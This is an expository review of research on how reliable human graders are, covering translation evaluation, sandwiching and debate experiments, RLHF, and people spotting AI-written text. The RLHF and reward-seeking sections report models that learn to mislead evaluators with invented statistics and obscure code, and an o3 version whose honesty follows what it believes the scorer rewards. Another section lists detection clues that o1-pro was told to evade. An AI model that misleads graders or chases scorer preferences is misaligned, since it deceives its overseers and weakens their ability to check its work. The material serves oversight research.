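After WMT adopted ESA, Popov and colleagues used the same scheme to regrade eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024, one of them human, with their own in-house evaluators. These evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English and training in grading, but they didn't need a degree or experience as translators, so they were close to trained generalists. Popov's team also recruited 13 professional translators through tests and interviews, and trained them in a more detailed scheme called RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

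| | WMT's graders, ESA | In-house evaluators, ESA | Selected translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per segment | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Rank of the human translation, by score | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right graders may matter even more than choosing the right grading scheme. But two-thirds of the increase in marked errors came from the in-house evaluators, who weren't required to be translators. They spent four times as long on each segment as WMT's graders and had extra examples of errors in Russian. The result is therefore better evidence for using careful, trained graders than for using professional translators.

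The overlap between the groups supports this. When two in-house evaluators graded the same segment, 59% of the errors they marked overlapped. The in-house evaluators caught 52% of the errors that the translators marked, and the translators caught 65% of those that the in-house evaluators marked. The two groups agreed about as well as the in-house evaluators agreed among themselves. The translators took 2.6 times as long and earned twice as much per hour, so each segment cost about five times as much to grade.

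Marking more errors doesn't necessarily make a grader more accurate, because some of the marks may be matters of taste. Popov and colleagues report that the translators also found 90% of the errors that WMT's graders had marked, but this figure is inflated because a segment with no WMT errors counts as 100% found. At least 35% of the segments must have had none, so on the remaining segments the translators found at most about 85%.

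*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) kept the graders the same and changed what they saw. Professional translators graded English-to-Japanese translations one at a time or up to four side by side. Showing three at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two graders' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points. However, the systems' average scores moved closer together by a similar proportion, so the graders may not have agreed any better about which translations were good. They were also no more consistent with themselves. When the same translation came up twice, a grader's two scores differed by about 10 points in both formats. The human translation rose from fifth of ten to third, though only about a point separated it from the translations ranked nearest to it.

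*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) has graders revise existing markings. Three people and two automatic systems first marked each document. One person then revised their own markings, the other two revised each other's, and two of the three also revised an automatic system's. None of the graders knew where the markings had come from. This design can help separate oversights from differences of opinion, because errors that people add to their own markings are probably ones they had missed.

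### Who grades for WMT now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the graders as professionals, but their backgrounds varied a lot across the 16 language pairs. Professional translators or linguists graded English into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Estonian and Icelandic, and Japanese into Chinese. A Czech university supplied linguists, researchers and students for three pairs, and the AI company Cohere used its own employees for Italian. For the other six pairs, including English into Russian and Arabic, the data company Toloka used what it calls its "paid expert crowd", bilingual native speakers who had performed well on its platform.

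All the ESA graders began with an interactive tutorial. The organisers dropped their earlier quality checks, which they considered expensive and unreliable. Every grader for a language instead completed the same control task of about an hour, which makes it possible to estimate each grader's harshness and reliability. Two people graded each segment. Across the language pairs, neither the graders' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Popov and colleagues' results rely heavily on both measures, which is a reason for caution about them.

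*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the released data from the larger 2026 evaluation. The data covers 48 systems and contains 102,060 items graded by 383 people, plus separate tutorial and attention-check items. Agreement can be measured for only the 19% of segment and system combinations that were graded more than once.

Even trained graders often highlight different errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared human MQM markings from WMT 2023. Graders' markings overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, so only about half of them matched. Agreement was extremely low for rare types of error. Rankings of systems can still be stable, because graders who highlight different errors may find similar numbers of them in each system's translations.

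Whether graders rank human translations above machine translations is also no longer a good test of the graders. In 2020 it was reasonable to suspect graders who preferred a machine translation. By 2025, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and the translators who graded for Popov and colleagues rated the best machine system as more accurate than the human translation (83.7 against 80.8) but less fluent (84.1 against 87.1).

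In the 2026 data, translations people wrote from scratch ranked first overall, though they covered only some language pairs and the systems weren't all graded on the same segments. Machine translations people had corrected ranked eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, and second when they averaged over documents. The choice of averaging method affected the ranking more than switching professionals from single scores to MQM did in the 2021 study.

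### Fields without a source text

Grading by error suits translation unusually well because a grader can compare each phrase with the source and show a colleague that "input signal" doesn't mean "sign of the input". Someone grading a summary of a court judgment can do much the same. No text contains the right answer for a reply to a person in distress or a proposal for an experiment, though a rubric like those for health answers can partly substitute for one.

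Fluency is the part of translation most like these harder cases, because graders can't use the source to settle whether a sentence sounds natural. Among Freitag and colleagues' MQM graders for Chinese to English, the harshest deducted 3.4 times as many points for fluency as the most lenient. For accuracy, the ratio was 1.8. We would expect this difference if a source text helps graders apply similar standards. For English to German, however, the ratios were almost equal, at 1.8 and 1.9.

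Other fields could develop shared categories of error, but they would also need to decide how much each error matters. Freitag and colleagues set a major error at 5 points because this gave a good balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart, not because readers had found major errors five times as bad as minor ones. That weighting may be adequate for comparing translation systems. In a medical answer, though, a fatal dose shouldn't count the same as five awkward phrases, and a total score could hide it.

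The professionals in the 2021 study had also assessed translations before, so their experience closely matched the task. Practising doctors usually lack that kind of experience, so replacing crowd workers with doctors may improve the grades by less than replacing them with translators did.

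## Sandwiching experiments

The crowd workers who overrated machine translations worked without help. They might have done better with an assistant that could explain the source text, and the cheapest assistant is a language model, possibly the one they are grading. If that works, developers would need fewer experts and could keep supervising models in subjects where the model knows more than any expert. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight.

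Sandwiching tests the idea on models that experts can still check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, credit the design to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model by any method that doesn't involve consulting the experts or their writing. The experts take part only at the end, to check how well the non-experts did.

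In one possible experiment, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on both medical research and a lot of nonsense from social media. They might accept only advice that stays the same however they phrase the question. Clinicians would then check how often that advice was right.

Sandwiching measures accuracy only if the expert judgments used as the reference are reliable. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. Most experiments use an answer key instead of experts, and the key may contain errors, as the audits of exam benchmarks found. Such errors matter less for comparing two methods on the same questions than for deciding whether non-experts match experts.

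### Answering exam questions with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment with ten people hired through the data company Surge AI. Five answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other five had five minutes per question to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, taken from the reading benchmark QuALITY. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a model made by Anthropic, then another 100 alone. They saw the correct answer after each question, which people actually overseeing a very capable model could not do.

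| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

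People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best result and much higher than people alone. They still fell short of the estimates for experts, although the 90% estimate for exam questions is only a guess by MMLU's makers at how a committee of experts would do.

The table covers four people per group because Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each for being too good. Working alone, these two scored 84% and 89%, higher than the others averaged with the model's help. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Leaving them out makes sense in an experiment on people who know less than the model, but a developer looking for reliable graders would want to find such people.

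Skilful questioning of the model may not explain why the pairs did better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern alone doesn't prove their explanation.

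A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. If people guess among the four options when they don't know, an accuracy of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they accepted the model's direct answer on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

That is almost exactly the 75.4% they scored. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, less than the 76.8% participants scored. They could ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it, so they probably did check some of its answers. On the exam questions, though, the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything that the person knew.

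### What the chatbot did to confidence

Access to the model made people much more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points. On the reading questions, calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points, because people working alone had greatly underestimated their accuracy.

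Pooling the votes made calibration worse. The pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The method multiplies the probabilities that each person gave to an option, which treats the people as independent sources. Two people who are each 80% sure of the same option would produce a pooled confidence of 98%. But these people had all consulted the same model, and if it misled one of them, it could easily have misled the others.

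### Two advisers who disagree

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a grader decides between them. Each adviser is meant to expose the other's false claims, which should give the honest side an advantage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on questions about stories from QuALITY. The graders couldn't read the story and saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. They could ask questions and decide when to stop.

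Nineteen people took part, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Graders were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, graders accepted it 40% of the time.

Debate did not make graders more accurate when GPT-4 played the advisers. They were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as people did, and it was bad at defending false answers, with graders right 87% of the time when it tried.

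Unusually, this study gave graders a reason to report their confidence honestly. Their score for each question was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Saying 50% every time scores −1, while putting only 1% on the right answer scores −6.6, so confident mistakes lower the average sharply. The graders in consultancies averaged −1.24, or roughly −1.05 without the penalty. They were right 74% of the time, and would have averaged −0.83 by saying 74% on every question. The graders in debates averaged about −0.8 without the penalty, but would have averaged −0.63 by saying 84% every time.

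Graders' overconfidence when they were most certain was a large part of the problem. In debates, the answers graders gave with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, graders tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues also examined why graders made mistakes, and often found several causes for one mistake. In 13 of the 25 mistaken consultancies, the grader never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 mistaken debates, the honest side failed to present important evidence. The grader overlooked a clear argument in nine, followed a false intuition in seven and stopped after a single round in six. Practice in grading might well prevent some of these mistakes. Another three came from a flawed question or a plainly wrong answer key, which practice would not fix.

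*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models could help people after all. It used the same kind of question as the first study but a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another model picked the most persuasive version. Human graders reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. Letting them ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

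These graders were close to trained generalists. Khan and colleagues put 30 people through a training phase and kept 21, based on how much they agreed with one another and the quality of their explanations. They deliberately didn't select for correct answers, because a developer without experts couldn't do so. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

The graders in Khan and colleagues' debates were underconfident, but the verdicts they were more confident in were more often right. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The discarded verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time. A developer could send those questions to an expert and accept the graders' verdicts on the rest. As in the earlier study, debates mostly failed because the honest side argued badly,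 while consultancies mostly failed because the grader didn't get the right quotations from the consultant.

We can't learn much about subject knowledge from either study, because the graders lacked the text, not the training to understand it. Any fluent reader can understand a quotation from a science-fiction story, but a sentence from a surgical manual may mean little to a layperson even after the software has verified it. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

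The graders also had no reason to favour either answer at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Consultancy also tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right.

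### Advice that is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline for debate, because a grader gains nothing by trusting it. Real models are right much more often. A fairer baseline is open consultation, in which the model gives the answer it favours and a grader can do well by accepting every answer. An oversight method is useful only if graders do better with it than they would by accepting every answer.

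Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this kind on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

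People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them. When the model's original answer was wrong, people answered correctly in only 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. The 38% slightly overstates how well people spotted the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it.

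Half of the participants first read arguments for both options, much like a one-round debate. They moved less towards the model's answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the study's main tests showed no reliable advantage. Their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. People who trust a source that is right three-quarters of the time will often score well, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

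The second study, by Recchia and colleagues, gave people better conditions. It hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

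| | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 53 or so | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 53 or so | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research alone | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions didn't help, perhaps because experts considered only about 40% of them likely to guide a non-expert well. The ten people in the last row, who never saw GPT-4's answer, were just as accurate on average, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it suggests that the model's answer pulled good and bad researchers towards the same 75%, which would make their verdicts more alike without making them more accurate.

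Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in the wrong ones rose less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who has just read a plausible answer looks for support, finds a source that backs up one of its claims, and counts this in favour of the conclusion. In the example question about Lojban, a person could correctly verify the translation of "at the funeral" without learning anything about which option was right.

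Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish it, because some of the wrong answers may have been wrong due to misleading online sources. A comparison group that researched each question before seeing the model's answer would help separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that comparison, having graders commit to a view before they see the model's answer seems an easy precaution. GPQA did something similar by having experts answer each question before seeing the key.

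### Specifying software step by step

Non-experts may do better if they decide what they want and leave the technical judgements to the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people specify websites. It splits a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of small decisions. The user picks or ranks options at each branch, or says they don't know or don't care. The system revises the remaining branches to fit these answers and finally writes a requirements document.

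Across 37 test cases, documents written with GPT-5 met 67.0% of the target requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation and 48.1% with no conversation. The paper's headline relative gain of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4%. But Gemini scored 46.4% with no conversation, and the gain over that score is 19%.

These figures are weak evidence about human graders, because a model played the user and an LLM judge scored the documents. Models had also written the target requirements, based on real websites. Zhou and colleagues hired only one non-expert, who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but one person's results can't show how well non-experts in general would do. Still, the design sensibly asks users what they want from a website, which they know best, and doesn't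 ask them to check whether the finished code is secure.

### Models that became more convincing

So far the graders have judged outputs from models that were not trained on their grades. Developers often do train models on people's grades, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade a set of outputs, a second model learns to predict the grades, and the developers train the main model to produce outputs with high predicted grades. Anything that impresses graders will then become more common, whether or not it is correct.

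In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with RLHF. For reading questions, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the story and a model's argument. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers checked the reading judgments against the consensus of readers who had no time limit, and the programming judgments against a full set of software tests.

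The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using predicted grades from an earlier study of similar questions or from general preferences collected on a public website. They had too few human grades for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the graders' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as the graders' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

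| | Reading, grades for similar questions | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the increase. The programming students also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval either.

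After training, the reading model was better at arguing for false answers. It contradicted itself less often and made up more believable statistics. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the students' simple tests. In one example, a program written after training passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easy to reject because it was clearly laid out and failed the student's first test.

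The students knew how to program, but they were still misled in the ten minutes they had. Professional programmers with a few hours might have caught many more of the errors. The models were also small and are now old. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than RLHF itself.

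After training, graders on the reading task more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. Graders on the programming task mostly approved them with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. These results are preliminary and don't measure calibration, because the payment scheme discouraged people from reporting 50% confidence.

### Models that favour the scorer

A model can become more convincing through trial and error without having an internal representation of the people who grade it. A model that does represent how its outputs are scored might also change its behaviour to suit whatever it believes earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its training, none of which had received safety training. The scorer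 was an automated process, not a person.

A model's ordinary behaviour can't show whether it pursues high scores or does what its developers want, because both lead to the same actions whenever the scorer rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a scorer that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a scorer that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

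| Broke the promise | Told that the scorer rewards finishing | Told that the scorer rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the scorer. On average over 14 tests, its coding style also shifted further towards the scorer's supposed preferences than the earlier version's did, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. In a separate comparison, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the scorer from 33 to 86 percentage points.

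The beliefs were artificial, and safety training might reduce the effect in released models. Still, developers often build automated scorers from human verdicts. If a model like this learned that graders trust long answers or never check citations, it could exploit those habits even in situations not covered in training.

### Why shared mistakes cost more than random ones

Training can still work when graders make many random mistakes, although fewer would be better. Suppose graders give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. They approve 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so right answers still earn a higher reward on average.

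A blind spot is different because it rewards one kind of wrong answer more than right ones. Suppose a second group of graders approves 80% of right answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of wrong answers that contain a convincing false statistic. At first, 70% of the model's answers are right, 28% are ordinary mistakes and 2% contain the false statistic. These graders are initially 78.5% accurate, compared with 70% for the random group.

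In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Real training is more complicated, but it pushes the shares in the same direction.

| Rounds of training | Right answers, random mistakes | Right answers, blind spot | Approval, blind spot | Graders' accuracy, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
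| 0 | 70% | 70% | 64% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 81% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99% | 86% | 82% | 70% |
| 20 | over 99% | 53% | 87% | 45% |
| 30 | over 99% | 17% | 92% | 18% |

The less accurate graders end up with the better model. When graders have the blind spot, training first improves the model by removing ordinary mistakes, but convincing mistakes then gradually come to dominate its answers. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model was steadily improving. The graders' accuracy collapses even though they haven't changed, because the model now mostly produces the kind of answer they can't judge. Graders' accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy afterwards.

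Hiring more graders with the same blind spot won't help, and replacing them with experts helps only if the experts recognise the false statistic. A developer needs a check that fails in different ways from the graders, and needs to run it on the trained model's outputs without using it in training. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, this check was the full set of software tests. For a medical or legal answer, it would have to be someone with the time and sources to look up each claim.

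## Teachers and frequent chatbot users identifying AI text

When someone grades AI output well, it is usually hard to tell whether they did so because they know the field or because they know what AI output looks like. Asking graders whether a person or a model wrote a text helps separate the two. The question has a known answer, so these experiments measure accuracy, and it is easy to find people with only one kind of experience. A teacher may have marked thousands of student essays but hardly ever used a chatbot, while a copywriter may correct a chatbot's drafts all day without knowing much about their subjects.

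### Teachers and student essays

*Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trainee and experienced teachers could identify AI-written essays. Each teacher read four essays in English: a weak and a strong one by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland, and a weak and a strong one by ChatGPT. To get the weak ChatGPT essay, the researchers gave the chatbot a scoring guide's description of low-quality work. For each essay, teachers said whether AI had written it and how sure they were, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Because the scale uses percentages, the study can test calibration directly.

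| | 89 trainee teachers | 200 experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays identified | 45.1% | 37.8% |
| Student essays identified | 53.7% | 73.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 49.4% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence | 77% | 80% |

The trainees did no better than guessing and the experienced teachers only a little better, but both groups were far more confident than their accuracy justified. A teacher who is right 55% of the time and always reports 80% confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

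The six-point difference in accuracy may not come from experience. The trainees were studying in Germany, knew that AI had written half the essays, and all read the same two student essays. The experienced teachers were native English speakers, knew only that AI had written some of the essays, and read randomly chosen student essays. Both groups read the same two ChatGPT essays, so the results depend heavily on those two texts.

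The experienced teachers correctly identified whether a student or ChatGPT had written 64% of the strong essays but only 47% of the weak ones, because they thought students had written nearly all the weak ones, including 89% of ChatGPT's. They seem to have known what a struggling student's writing looks like without realizing that a chatbot could imitate it.

In the study's regression, teachers who wrongly credited the weak ChatGPT essay to a student were about 84% confident on average, while the few who identified it correctly were about 75% confident. A school that used a second reader only when teachers were unsure would have missed many of these mistakes.

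Other professionals have had similar trouble. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments. In one, 63 university lecturers identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's. Cox, Heyman and Yan found that 69 high school teachers did better, picking the ChatGPT essay from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 62% for 140 students. But picking from a pair is easier than judging an essay alone, and expertise in the essay's subject didn't predict who did well.

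### People who use chatbots for writing

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had freelancers judge 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Models wrote the other half using the titles and subtitles of the human articles, so the topics matched. The graders labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasoning, without being told which answers were right.

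Five people graded the first 60 articles. Four of them didn't use chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, and averaged about 52% accuracy. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, who did about as well. These five frequent users graded all 300 articles, in batches of 30 human and 30 AI articles. The table shows their accuracy.

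| Source of the AI articles | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 75% | 100% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 88% | 97% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 95% | 90% | 58% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| o1-pro, avoiding known clues | 83% | 88% | 48% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
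| All 300 articles | 95% | 88% | 79% | 96% | 96% | 99.7% |

The frequent users averaged 91% individually, and their majority vote was wrong on one article. If they had made independent mistakes at the rates in the table, the majority would have been wrong on one or two articles, so pooling their votes worked about as well as it could. Unlike the practitioners who predicted A/B tests, the frequent users relied on different clues from one another, so they seldom made the same mistake.

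The frequent users averaged 95% on GPT-4o's articles whether or not they were paraphrased, whereas Binoculars, an automatic detector, dropped from catching every AI article to catching 60% after paraphrasing. For the last batch, the researchers paid the five users to list the clues they used, then instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The majority vote was still right every time, but User 3 mistook all 30 AI articles for human work. User 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

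The infrequent users were nearly as confident as the frequent ones, averaging 4.03 out of 5 on the first batch compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. A developer couldn't have used these confidence ratings to find the good graders, although the ratings don't measure calibration.

Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is among frequent users. People who edit text for a living may also read more closely, and the study can't separate the effect of close reading from that of experience with chatbots. Cox and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT didn't predict accuracy, which counts against the theory. But their study seems to date from soon after ChatGPT's release, when few teachers or students can have spent months correcting its prose.

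### What the graders noticed

Russell and colleagues sorted the frequent users' explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned. An explanation could mention several kinds, and the shares include explanations for wrong verdicts.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What frequent users associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only... but also", and examples in threes |
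| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Few errors, dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The infrequent users looked at some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused. The infrequent users also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite was true. They suspected any article with a neutral tone, so they accused many human writers.

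Even the frequent users missed many clues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five users noticed that AI tends to reuse certain names. Pointing out clues like this would probably have made the others more accurate, at least on articles by those models.

### Why brief training did little

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to teach crowd workers to recognise text by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models. Each worker judged five passages of just over 100 words, taken from stories, news articles or recipes. Without training, workers were right 49.9% of the time. Separate groups did one of three short training exercises before judging the passages.

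| Training | Accuracy | Said "definitely" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | 49% |
| Three practice passages, with answers and explanations | 55% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs, with answers and explanations | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice passages produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, and the gain wasn't reliable for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The share of verdicts that workers called definite rose by about 14 percentage points, much more than their accuracy did. Agreement among workers stayed very low, with an alpha of at most 0.11.

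Many untrained workers thought that a machine couldn't write grammatically or describe a pirate who misses his family, so they attributed about two-thirds of all passages to people. The practice passages corrected this misconception, and workers then identified about half of the machine-written passages, up from 36%. But they also mistook slightly more human-written passages for machine-written ones, because they had become more suspicious in general without learning much about how to tell the two apart.

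People can learn from three examples that a machine writes well, but not which of its habits recur. After practice, workers' explanations referred to the content of a passage about twice as often. This was sensible, since GPT-3's mistakes were more often in content than grammar, but workers still had to work out for themselves which oddities of content were typical of a machine. The passages were also short, so each contained few clues.

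People who write with a chatbot see far more examples of its text, and they know the chatbot wrote each one because they asked for it. This may be why Russell and colleagues' frequent users did well without any feedback during the study. Feedback can also help people without that background. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech speakers who were told the right answer after each judgment became more accurate and better calibrated.

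### Whether the clues still work

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on frequent users with the models of late 2026, and some of the clues those users relied on are now out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words typical of AI in papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them had more than doubled in frequency, but by 2026 seven of those 11, most clearly "delve", were rarer than before ChatGPT. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a similar turnover in Korean, with words typical of older models becoming rarer as those typical of newer models spread.

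A clue that suggests human writing can even come to suggest AI. The frequent users thought that AI avoided dashes, but GDPval, published later the same year, noted that OpenAI's models often used em dashes. A good grader can also fall behind quickly. User 3 caught 28 of 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, then only 5 of 30 by o1-pro, which came out during the study.

AI-written text still contains enough signs to identify it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 860 documents, including mixed cases. The model recognised 96.5% of the entirely AI-written documents and all of the entirely human ones. For fiction, *StoryScope* (2026) separated human from AI stories with a macro F1 of 0.93 using only narrative features, such as tidy chains of cause and effect. These features should remain useful signs for longer than favourite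 words, because removing them means restructuring the story. Neither result shows that people can find these signs.

Automatic detectors can go out of date too. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4 on passages from maths-heavy papers, written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of them as AI or mixed. *SnapJudge*'s own detectors also did worse on these models, but largely recovered after retraining on a small number of new examples. People who keep using the latest models may similarly update their sense of AI prose, though nobody has tested this.

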